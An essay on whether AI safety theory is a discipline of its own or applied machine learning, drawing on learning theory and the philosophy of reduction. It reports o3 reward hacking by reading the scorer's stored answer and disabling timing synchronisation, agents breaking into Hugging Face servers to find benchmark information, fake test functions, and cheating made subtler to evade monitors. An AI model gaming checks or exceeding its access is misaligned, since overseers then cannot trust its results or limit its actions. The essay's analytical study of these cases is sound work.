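# Is AI Safety Theory a Discipline of Its Own or Applied Machine Learning?

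## The question and its background

AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its researchers study why systems misbehave, test them for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make their goals and behaviour match what people intend (alignment), and write proposals for regulation. Most of these systems come from machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a person. It is therefore unclear whether the field's theory, meaning its general concepts, theorems and explanations, has content that machine learning lacks or is machine learning theory applied, so far incompletely, to one kind of problem. The answer affects who should do the research, what they should learn first, and how much anyone can trust predictions about systems that do not exist yet.

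### One failure and three ways to describe it

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models carry out technical tasks on their own, describes an example involving OpenAI's model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked o3 to write a very fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. A scoring program would work out the correct answer, run o3's kernel, compare the two results and time the run. When the scorer was present, o3's kernel traced back through the running functions to find the answer the scorer had already worked out, and returned that instead of calculating its own. It also disabled the synchronisation step that the timing depended on, so the kernel seemed to finish almost instantly.

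Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Misunderstanding the user does not seem to be the cause. METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. The rate of cheating varied widely, though. An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, and in every run on one task from a different set, RE-Bench. This may be because the model could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, although those tasks may also be harder.

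METR considered the behaviour fairly benign at the time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find information about the benchmark used to score them.

A machine learning researcher would probably start with the training signal. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that the reward only partly specifies the objective, so training reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward, whether or not it is a real solution. On this account, such behaviour is unsurprising, and the remedy is to repair the environment. *Maco-RL* (2026) illustrates this approach. Its team found models copying fixes from a software project's stored history, which still contained the later correction of the bug. The team deleted that history and leftover copies of the finished code, protected the test files, and discussed the problem as one of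 "environment integrity".

A safety engineer would describe the hazard here as a scorer that the program under test can read and alter. Safety engineering, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), identifies the ways a system can lead to unwanted outcomes, estimates how likely each one is, and recommends ways to reduce the total risk. METR's percentages give a first estimate of likelihood, probably an underestimate, since its two detection methods each missed cases that the other caught. Very little in this description depends on how o3 came to behave as it did, and an engineer could write much the same report about a contractor with access to his own inspection records.

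A theorist of agents would look at the relation between a system and its reward. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that from the agent's point of view a flaw in the reward "is not a bug, but simply how the environment works". They also argued more generally that something physical has to compute any reward, even the score in a board game, and that an agent that can act broadly enough could tamper with the sensor or transistors that do so. No implementation of an abstract objective can therefore be perfectly faithful, because some sequences of actions replace the objective itself. The argument applies to any agent that pursues a reward, whatever its design.

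All of these descriptions can be true of the same run, but they lead to different expectations. Someone who blames loopholes in the environment expects the cheating to stop once they are closed. The theorist expects the system to find another way to cheat if it is capable enough and the pressure to score is strong. The evidence so far does not settle which of them is right. METR cites an OpenAI finding that a model trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheats in cleverer ways that are harder for a monitor to catch. However, that finding is about penalizing cheating, and METR suggests that patching the scoring code might hold up better.

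### How training works and what its theory covers

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it using data (for a language model, a huge body of text) and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right ones, such as the word that actually came next. An optimisation algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the step size. After many steps, the model has a low loss on its training data, and it usually does well on similar data it was not trained on.

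Reinforcement learning, which developers use to turn language models into agents that write code or operate tools, trains them on a reward instead. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes outputs like those that scored well more likely.

*SimHack* (2026) describes a model that solves programming problems and earns a reward of r = 0.5c + 3p for each attempt. Here c is 1 if the code compiles, and p is 1 if the code passes either the real tests or a weaker check that the researchers left open to abuse; otherwise each is 0. In one version, the weaker check runs a function whose name, but not its code, appears in the prompt, so the model can supply its own. A correct solution earns 3.5, and so does a wrong solution with a fake test function that approves everything. A wrong solution without the fake function earns 0.5 if it compiles. The algorithm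 receives no other information about what the programmer wanted. If the model produces the fake test more often than the right answer, training will strengthen the fake.

Machine learning theory is the study of how and why this procedure works. It covers whether the small steps reach a low loss, how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data, and how that gap depends on the amount of data and the size of the model. Its classical guarantees assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data. CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University) points out in an overview of the field that a great deal is still missing. Engineers can use control theory to show that an aircraft is extremely unlikely to fail, but nobody can yet produce a similar guarantee for a modern machine learning system.

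Machine learning theory covers part of the o3 case. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests, so it presumably picked up the habit of cheating in training and carried it over to tasks that looked similar. How habits carry over is a question about generalisation, which machine learning theory studies. The flaw in the reward is a separate problem, because a wrong objective, as Amodei and colleagues observe, leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A theory of how well models minimise a given loss does not cover whether that loss was the right one.

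### From arguments about agents to machine learning problems

The worry about wrong objectives predates modern machine learning. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the more independence people give a learning machine, the more it may act against their wishes. From the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, developed the concern at the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe MIRI as influential in the growth of the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

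Much of the argument depended on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Neither claim involves data, parameters or loss functions, and both would apply to an agent programmed by hand.

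*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, restated part of this concern in machine learning terms. They argued that people can discuss accidents without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which can make the discussion speculative and imprecise, and that it is usually better to focus on practical issues with current techniques. They defined an accident as a case where a designer has an objective or task in mind, but the system designed and deployed for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where in the design process something goes wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the running example.

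The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may turn off its cameras (reward hacking). Or the designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often. People in the office cannot tell the robot whether to throw away each object on the floor, so it has to generalize from a few answers, a problem that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls scalable oversight. Learning can also go wrong when the objective is right. The robot may try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (a failure of safe exploration), or use strategies it learned in the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

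Amodei and colleagues found a sizeable earlier machine learning literature on exploration and distributional shift but much less on wrong objectives, and the existing work on reward hacking was mostly theoretical. They also considered the objection that wrong objectives might have nothing in common and only reflect individual designers' mistakes, in which case there would be no general problem of wrong objectives to study.

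They replied that the mistakes have general causes. A designer can often observe only part of what matters. A measure that tracks success in ordinary conditions can also stop tracking it under strong optimisation, an effect that economists call Goodhart's law. For example, cleaning normally uses up bleach, so a designer might reward a cleaning robot for using bleach, and the robot might then pour it down the drain. If they are right, a theory would have general causes to explain. That theory need not belong to machine learning, and Goodhart's law suggests that some of it may come from other fields.

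A founding research director at the British government's AI safety institute has given a less flattering account of the restatement. His blog essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* dates the adoption of the term "AI safety" to around 2015 and describes it as an effort to make research on human extinction legitimate by adding topics such as self-driving cars that do not crash, with *Concrete Problems* as an example. This is one insider's reading, and it is compatible with the reason *Concrete Problems* itself gives, which is precision. If he is even partly right, the new vocabulary may not have carried over everything in the old arguments.

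Later agendas moved further into machine learning. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) listed robustness, monitoring, alignment and reducing hazards in deployment as problems ready for research, and defined their subject as "ML research aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial". By contrast, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the 2016 problems with real-world cases and looked for aspects of those cases that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

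AI safety institutions grew alongside the research agendas. DeepMind's safety team published its own classification of the problems in 2018. Britain and the United States each founded a government AI safety institute in 2023, and several other governments agreed in 2024 to join them in a network. In January 2025, a group of 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, published the first *International AI Safety Report*.

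### Three answers and four tests

Definitions of AI safety still differ on whether it is part of machine learning. CSET calls it "an area of machine learning research" that looks for the causes of unintended behaviour and develops tools against it. The Wikipedia entry, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote alongside CSET's definition, calls it "an interdisciplinary field focused on preventing accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences". The definitions differ partly in scope. Wikipedia's explicitly includes misuse, which CSET's covers only if read broadly, and CSET's overview leaves topics such as the training of human operators outside its technical focus.

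Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat both as versions of the idea that AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This idea defines the field by its purpose but leaves open where its theory comes from.

One possible answer is that safety theory is applied machine learning. Its concepts and laws would come from machine learning theory, and a better account of how models learn and generalise would eventually answer its questions. Another is that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering that applies that field's methods to AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject this view because it excludes work that aims to reduce harm without engineering methods, such as the argument from instrumental convergence or proposals for licensing. But they grant that many of the technical topics fit it, so their objection is stronger against the view as an account of the whole field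 than as an account of its technical core.

The remaining answer is that AI safety is a discipline of its own. Whether that is true depends largely on what "discipline" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply the word to "any recognizably cohesive community of researchers engaged in inquiry into a subject matter", and AI safety already meets that standard. A stricter definition requires problems, concepts, methods and standards that the field does not simply borrow. This definition gives four tests, each of which can be illustrated with reward hacking.

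- **Own concepts:** can a machine learning researcher replace "reward hacking" with a term such as "misspecified objective" and lose nothing?
- **Own laws:** is there a general statement about reward hacking that holds across a wide class of systems, predicts cases nobody has seen, and does not follow from machine learning theory?
- **Own methods:** do safety researchers gather and judge evidence in ways that neither machine learning nor safety engineering already supplies?
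- **Own community:** do the people who study reward hacking as a safety problem publish, cite and train one another separately from those who study it as a defect in training?

The results can differ. A field can have a community but borrow all its theory, and it can have useful concepts long before it has laws. Community is the weakest evidence on a question about theory, since shared funding or a shared worry can hold researchers together even if they have no theory.

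### What "applied" means

An applied theory is not necessarily second-rate, although universities have often treated it that way. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon separated the natural sciences, which study how things are, from the design sciences, which ask how human-made things ought to be in order to attain goals. He counted engineering, medicine and architecture among the design sciences. Herley and van Oorschot's review of computer security research, *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, quotes his complaint that engineering schools gradually became schools of physics and mathematics after the Second World War. In his account, academic respectability called for subjects that were "intellectually tough, analytic, formalizable, and teachable", while much of what people knew about design was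 "cook-booky". Simon argued that a proper science of design was possible and already emerging.

Simon's example of time-sharing, which lets many users work on one computer at once, is close to the situation in AI. He recalls that designers had only fragments of theory to guide them. Most early systems had serious deficiencies, and most predictions of their performance were startlingly inaccurate. Researchers learned mainly by building the systems and observing them, so they were studying a human artefact empirically.

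Herley and van Oorschot warn that results about particular software may not generalise or last, and remark that the atomic structure of the elements has changed less in ten million years than computer ecosystems have in ten. METR's figure of 0.7% has this weakness because it describes one version of one model on one set of tasks. The claim that training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward is much more likely to hold after o3 is obsolete.

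In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Donald Stokes challenged the assumption that research must be either basic or applied. According to Brookings, the book's publisher, he was responding to the split between the two that Vannevar Bush had written into American science policy after World War II. Stokes classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether it has a use in view. Niels Bohr sought only understanding in his model of the atom, Thomas Edison sought only use in his work on commercial electric lighting, and Louis Pasteur sought both. Stokes called this combination use-inspired basic research.

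Some research has neither aim, such as Stokes's example of the careful records of species and markings behind a field guide to birds. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, shows that Stokes did not rank the quadrants, though many readers have taken the grid as a ranking with Pasteur at the top. Klahr also shows that Stokes expected ideas to travel in every direction, including from applied work back to basic science.

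AI safety is defined by the aim of reducing harm, so it always has a practical use in view. On Stokes's grid it can therefore sit with Edison or with Pasteur, and different parts of it probably sit in different places. Deleting a project's history so that models cannot copy from it is Edison's kind of work, while explaining why measures of success fail under strong optimisation would be Pasteur's. Neither placement settles whether safety theory is an applied layer of machine learning, because that depends on which field's concepts and laws its explanations use. Pasteur trained as a chemist, but his studies of practical problems laid the foundations of microbiology, which chemists could not have derived from the chemistry of their day.

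## The case that safety theory is applied machine learning

Microbes consist of chemicals, so someone who holds the applied view can accept the point about Pasteur and add that a finished chemistry would account for microbes too. The equivalent claim about AI is that safety theory looks independent only because machine learning theory is unfinished. As an argument, it runs as follows:

1. A trained model and its inputs determine all the behaviour that matters for safety.
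2. The architecture, data and training procedure determine the trained model.
3. A complete machine learning theory would predict the behaviour from the architecture, data, training procedure and inputs.
4. A complete machine learning theory would therefore contain safety theory.

Some theorists already classify the subject this way. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the theory of large language models into six stages, from preparing the data to evaluating the result, and alignment is one of them. The paper lists whether robust alignment is mathematically achievable among that stage's fundamental problems. Many of the results it collects look like ordinary machine learning theory. For example, it describes a finding by Qi and colleagues that current safety training mostly changes the first few words of a model's answer, which is enough to produce a refusal but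 leaves the harmful knowledge in place.

### Behaviour and harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the claim that a model and its inputs determine everything relevant to safety. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, argues that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. One of its examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails a victim a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, while the malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never receives. A marketing department could ask for much the same text, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

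They make a similar point about disinformation, citing research that found true but misleading posts on social media did about 50 times more than false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. Someone could therefore mislead people by asking a scrupulously honest model for an accurate summary of a news story and adding misleading context afterwards.

The claim about behaviour still holds, because the model's weights, the prompt and the random numbers used to pick each word determine what the model writes. But two identical outputs can differ in how much harm they do, and even a perfect theory of outputs would not account for the difference. Defenders of the applied view could respond by counting the whole setting as an input, including the web page and the person who opens the email. The theory would then have to predict what criminals and office workers do, which is beyond the scope of machine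 learning theory.

The same problem arises with physical systems. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that a robot spilling water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. The participants had no single definition of safety but agreed that it depends on context. They thought progress would need ideas from four research communities: machine learning theory, human interaction with AI, the building of large models, and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification).

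Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They also allow exceptions such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. This seems right. The model matters a great deal in METR's o3 case, because the misbehaviour could be seen in the code o3 wrote without knowing who would eventually use the kernel.

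Even an accurate predictive theory of learning contains no account of which outcomes are harmful, because it takes the loss or reward as given. Suppose such a theory had predicted that o3 would find the scorer's stored answer and return it. That counts as cheating because METR wanted a fast kernel. In a security exercise, the prediction would be the same, but finding the stored answer might have been the whole task.

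An applied field usually gets its goals from somewhere other than the science it applies. Doctors apply biochemistry, for example, although it does not define health. That machine learning does not define harm is therefore a smaller problem for the applied view than it may appear, but it does narrow the conclusion. At best, a complete machine learning theory would contain the part of safety theory that predicts what models do, and people would have to supply the account of harm and much of the account of the setting.

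### From the training recipe to the model

The claim that architecture, data and training determine the model is the most secure of the premises. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of a deep learning system, which is built from neural networks with many layers: an architecture (the arrangement of those layers), a dataset, a task in the form of a loss, and a learning rule with its settings and starting values. Researchers can write down the equations that govern training and record every weight at every step, a degree of access that few sciences have to what they study. According to the paper, the obstacle is complexity, because the ingredients interact in ways that nobody can easily calculate.

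The premise needs two small corrections. A model's starting values are usually random, so the same recipe can produce different models unless it specifies those values. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts become its training data, so the recipe has to specify the environment and the reward instead of a fixed dataset.

With these repairs the premise is close to true by definition, but it isn't enough to establish the applied view. Even if the recipe determines the model, we may not be able to work out the model from the recipe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, that a complete theory could let us do so.

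### What classical theory guarantees

Machine learning theory already has some exact and useful results. Suppose a developer runs a finished model on n independent test cases and finds that it fails on a share p̂ of them. Let p be the true failure rate over the whole distribution that the cases came from. Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory from 1963, limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

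P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 tests, ε is √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.0136, so the measured failure rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. If the model failed 50 of the 10,000 tests, or 0.5%, its true failure rate is very probably below 1.9%.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works, so it holds for a language model with a trillion parameters just as it does for a coin. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests, and a margin of 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million. Sharper inequalities help when failures are rare, although testing for very rare failures is hard with any method.

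The more serious limit is that p is the failure rate only for the distribution tested. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests but on 60% of requests to work unsupervised for a whole day, and only one test case in a thousand is a long job. Its overall failure rate in testing is about 0.16%. If long jobs then become one in ten of users' requests, the failure rate rises to about 6.1%. The model has not changed and Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but the bound applies to a mix of requests that the model no longer receives. Alur and colleagues make the general point that statistical guarantees rest on assumptions about inputs that may not hold in practice, and that the methods are brittle under distribution shift.

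The inequality also requires that nobody chose the model by looking at the test cases. Training violates this condition because the algorithm selects parameters that fit the training data. The simplest classical solution is to make the bound hold for every model the algorithm could have selected. If there are M such models, the margin becomes √(ln(40M) / 2n).

The formula works well for a small family of models. But a network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. With 10,000 training examples, the formula allows the error on new data to exceed the training error by more than 2,300 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so this limit rules nothing out.

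Theorists have much better bounds than this one, but the difficulty remains. Simon and colleagues write that classical theory gave clean guarantees for simple learning systems, but that neural networks learn and generalise better than the theory can guarantee or explain.

### Equal on the training data, different elsewhere

Explaining why neural networks generalise at all is not enough to explain how they generalise. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that how they generalise is the central scientific problem of alignment. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in different ways, so they can behave differently on new inputs.

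Suppose every urgent message in an assistant's training data comes from a manager, every other message comes from someone else, and the right response is to act at once on the managers' messages. One network might learn to act at once on messages from managers, and another to act at once on urgent messages. Both would have the same training loss and the same score on any test drawn from similar messages. But only the second would act at once on a stranger's urgent request to transfer money.

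Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, because the training data do not single out one solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues connect it to alignment, observing that most current methods work through the data. Developers fine-tune a model on chosen examples or reward the answers people prefer, which shapes the model's internal structure only indirectly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard testing cannot give adequate assurance for very general systems in wide use, and that researchers need to understand how patterns in data become structure inside a model.

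The mathematics they propose to build on is singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades for a class of models that includes neural networks. Most of its results treat learning as Bayesian inference. Each region of the space of possible parameters has a probability, which is higher if the parameters there fit the data well and if a large part of the region fits almost as well. For a region around a solution with average loss ℓ, after n training examples, the negative logarithm of this probability is approximately

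nℓ + λ log n

plus a constant that is the same for every region. The number λ, the local learning coefficient, measures the complexity of the solution. Simple solutions sit in broad basins, where small changes to the parameters make little difference, and have a low λ.

Now compare a simple but misaligned solution u with a complex, aligned solution v that fits the data slightly better. The simple one remains more probable as long as

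n / log n < (λ_v − λ_u) / (ℓ_u − ℓ_v)

If the complexities differ by 5 and the losses by 0.001, the right-hand side is 5,000, and the misaligned solution remains favored until there are about 54,500 examples. Even when the data correctly specify what the developers want, training can still favor a simplification of it. If the two solutions behave identically on the training distribution, their losses are equal and only the difference in complexity matters. More data of the same kind then strengthens the preference for the simpler solution.

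It is unclear how far this carries over to real training, which moves the parameters in small steps and does not calculate Bayesian probabilities. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The networks received pairs of numbers from a linear relationship and had to predict the next one. They could learn a method that worked for any such relationship or memorise the relationships in the training set. During training, the networks first approached the general method, which had the lower estimated λ, and later memorised the training relationships. The Bayesian theory predicts this order, with training steps in place of examples, but the evidence comes from one small task.

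In that experiment, the simpler solution was also the one most people would want. The formula predicts a preference for simplicity, and whether this helps or hurts depends on which solution is simpler. Swapping the labels "aligned" and "misaligned" would not change the mathematics.

The paper proposes two lines of research. One would give interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, a mathematical basis in Bayesian statistics and related theories. The other, which it calls patterning, would work in the opposite direction, starting from a desired structure and finding which patterns to put into the data to produce it. Both are recognisably machine learning theory. If the paper is right, much of what alignment needs is a better theory of generalisation. Its argument is probably the strongest support for the applied view in the alignment literature.

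Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of steam engines to answer the objection that engineers reached today's capabilities with hardly any theory and may be able to align models the same way. Steam engines began with practical tinkering, but fatal accidents followed as engineers pushed pressures and temperatures higher, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison supports the view that theory is useful outside familiar conditions, but it does not show that a comparable theory is possible for neural networks. The researchers also concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be intractable.

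### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic. They draw on five bodies of work to argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging, and they propose calling it "learning mechanics". It would explain how gradients, the slopes of the loss, move a network's parameters during training, much as mechanics in physics explains how forces move objects through space. They want it to start from first principles and make quantitative predictions about training, internal representations, final weights and performance.

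The training equations of some simplified networks can be solved exactly. A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, without the nonlinear steps of an ordinary network. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues solved its training equations under certain starting conditions and found that it learns the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, so the simplified network seems to capture something real about how they learn.

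Other results come from treating a network as infinitely wide, much as physicists derive the ideal gas law for an infinite number of particles. Very wide networks can train in two ways. In the "lazy" regime, the weights barely move even though the loss falls, while in the "rich" regime, the network develops new internal features. The scale of the network's output strongly affects which regime occurs. In one experiment, the same 200-neuron network trained in the rich regime when its output was multiplied by 0.1 and in the lazy regime when it was multiplied by 30.

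A third group consists of regularities that researchers found by measurement. The best known are scaling laws, in which the loss falls as a power of computation, data or network size. Nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponents in advance.

Another regularity concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss. When researchers train a typical network on its whole dataset at every step, with step size η, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays there. A simple case explains part of this. If the loss is ½hθ², its slope is hθ, and one training step turns θ into (1 − ηh)θ. θ shrinks towards zero only if the curvature h is below 2/η. Above that value, each step overshoots by more than the last. Real losses also have higher-order terms, which push the network back towards regions of lower curvature.

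The theory has also helped engineers set hyperparameters, the numbers they choose before training, such as the step size. Researchers calculated how these should change as networks get wider, so engineers can now tune a small network with little compute and reuse its settings on a large one.

Finally, different systems can be surprisingly similar. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and as language models improve, their internal representations grow more similar to those of vision models. Behaviour shared by many systems probably depends on what those systems have in common, which makes a simple explanation more likely. However, a 2026 result cited by Simon and colleagues shows that the apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure similarity.

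This progress is impressive, but most of it concerns coarse statistics and average cases, while safety often depends on unusual runs. A scaling law could accurately predict the next model's average loss and still leave open whether the model will cheat on 0.7% of its runs or on all of them. Simon and colleagues explicitly favour accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. That is a sensible choice for a young science of training, but it makes the theory they foresee weakest on the unusual cases that many safety questions concern.

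The paper presents safety mainly as a hoped-for use of learning mechanics, which it says should provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work". It also says that regulators will find it difficult to govern a technology nobody can clearly describe. It lists ten open problems that it expects a theory to solve within the next decade, such as predicting the exponents of scaling laws and explaining why some optimisation algorithms work better than others. None is specifically about safety, though one is to formally define the features that networks learn, which would help interpretability.

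Critics say a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to explain high-level behaviour. Simon and colleagues answer that researchers can study deep learning at the level of physics, biology or psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics, and interpretability is the biology. The psychology includes a model's capabilities, personality and goals, and they place it farthest from learning mechanics. They think all three levels will probably be necessary.

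On this picture, even a successful learning mechanics would not be the complete theory that the applied view needs. Supporters of the applied view could define machine learning theory more broadly, to include the biology and the psychology. The third premise would then look more plausible, but partly because the definition would cover the study of models' goals, which is much of what alignment researchers already do.

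### Theory that nobody has applied and theory that nobody has

Calling safety theory an incomplete application of machine learning can mean two things. One is that the theory exists but people have not used it. For example, a company that publishes a failure rate without giving the number of tests or the source of the prompts has neglected a result more than sixty years old. The remedy in such cases is mostly better training and stricter habits.

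In other cases, the theory doesn't exist yet. Nobody can calculate from the data and architecture which of several equally good solutions training will reach, or derive how much a model that learns to cheat on one set of programming tasks will cheat on others. Calling safety theory "applied machine learning" in these cases is a prediction that machine learning will eventually provide the answers. Hiring more machine learning theorists may well help, but they would have to do new basic research rather than apply existing results.

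Safety researchers are doing some of this research. Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the mechanisms inside trained networks, as closely associated with the AI safety community. They also credit it with discoveries that theorists then set out to explain. One is the induction head, a component of a language model that helps it continue patterns from earlier in a text. It is therefore hard to see this work as only applying a finished science. But an explanation of induction heads belongs to machine learning regardless of who funded it, so this work is not evidence for a separate safety theory.

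### Would a complete theory contain safety theory?

Even if machine learning theory were complete and all the premises were true, the conclusion would still need an account of what it means for one theory to contain another. Philosophers call this reduction, and Ernest Nagel gave the standard account its best-known form in 1961. On this account, reducing one science to another requires deriving the first science's laws from those of the more basic one. Since the two usually use different terms, the derivation also needs "bridge laws" to connect them.

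Jerry Fodor attacked this model in *Special Sciences* (1974). He starts with a law of a higher-level science such as economics or psychology, of the form "S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations". Reducing it to physics requires a physical law, "P₁ brings about P₂", and bridge laws stating that S₁ corresponds to P₁ and S₂ to P₂.

His example is Gresham's law, the claim that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, which are all physical events, but some involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some dollar bills, and some the signing of a cheque. A physical description of them all would be, in his words, "wildly disjunctive", a long list joined by "or", with no physical law about the things on it. The bridge law would also have to cover every system of money that could exist. Economists can therefore have a real generalisation that physicists cannot restate as a physical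 law, even though physics covers everything that happens in each exchange.

Fodor's argument separates two claims that the case for applied machine learning treats as one. The first is that every event in the higher-level science is also an event of the lower-level kind, and the second is that the higher-level categories match lower-level ones. Showing that the recipe determines the model establishes, at most, something like the first claim. Reduction also requires the second, so it fails if very different arrangements can produce the same higher-level property, which philosophers call multiple realisability. The Brains Blog's *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* describes the view that multiple realisability makes the special sciences autonomous as the "received view" in the philosophy of science.

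Reward hacking seems to be defined by a relation between a score, whoever is pursuing it, and what somebody wanted the score to measure. o3 did it by finding an answer in the scorer's memory, and the model in SimHack did it by writing a fake test function. An office robot could do it by turning off its cameras, and a contractor could do it by falsifying paperwork. There may be no pattern of weights or gradients that matches this relation.

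In one respect, machine learning is in a weaker position than physics in Fodor's example. Physics covers every monetary exchange, but machine learning theory does not cover the contractor or a hand-written program. If some generalisations are true of both of these and of trained models, as researchers in agent foundations hope, they extend beyond the subject matter of machine learning.

Fodor did not think his reasons were conclusive, since whether the categories of two sciences match is an empirical matter, and his critics have replied in several ways. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, discusses an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch wide passes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. Putnam held that the shapes explain this and that a description of the peg's molecules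 does not. Sober replies that the molecular account does explain it, though perhaps in more detail than most people want, because there is "a difference between explaining too much and not explaining at all".

Sober adds that chemistry would still explain why smoking causes cancer if different cigarettes contained different carcinogens. Similarly, an account of o3's training could explain why o3 cheats, even if other systems cheat for other reasons. A general explanation covers more cases but gives less detail about each. He sees no objective reason why science should always prefer the general one.

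Jaegwon Kim, one of the earlier critics whom Sober lists, defended local reductions. On this approach, psychology might reduce to neurology in humans and to electronics in machines, with separate bridge laws for each. This suits AI safety rather well, because most systems that worry safety researchers today are neural networks trained with gradients, and many are transformers. A reduction that worked only for these systems would be very useful, and very few engineers would mind that it didn't cover contractors.

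The similarities between networks that learning mechanics describes also support the applied view. If networks with different architectures and data arrive at similar internal representations, then reward hacking or deception may have fewer realisations within deep learning than Fodor's argument suggests. Nobody has shown this for either, and similar representations need not produce similar goals. But researchers can investigate it by looking for one internal mechanism behind reward hacking in many different models. Fodor (1997) maintained his position in a second paper on the subject, despite criticism.

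These replies make a local reduction to machine learning theory a reasonable hope for current systems, and they weaken the claim that safety theory must be independent. Fodor's argument also starts from a higher-level law, Gresham's, which he only asks the reader to suppose is true. An independent safety theory would need its own generalisations that hold across different kinds of system, and multiple realisability does not provide them.

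## Whether safety theory has concepts of its own

A general law of AI safety would need concepts to state it in, just as Gresham's law needs the concept of money. The field has many terms, but some may only rename things machine learning researchers already study. One way to find out is to try to define each concept using only loss, data and generalisation. The attempt succeeds if the new definition covers the same cases and supports the same predictions. It succeeds easily for overfitting, which is a large gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. If the definition leaves out part of a concept, that part may come from another field, or safety researchers may have added it.

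A concept can be defined entirely in machine learning terms and still be useful, as overfitting is. Some concepts can't be defined that way only because they are vague, so the lack of such a definition doesn't by itself show that safety theory has discovered something new.

### Safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety by its aim of reducing harm, which they call the Safety Conception. They reject both the safety engineering view and what they call the Catastrophic Conception, on which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. They find signs of the latter view in many places, including Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of their subject, which stresses "long-term and long-tail risks". Most researchers would probably accept the Safety Conception if asked, but in practice the field often treats work on biased algorithms or privacy as marginal.

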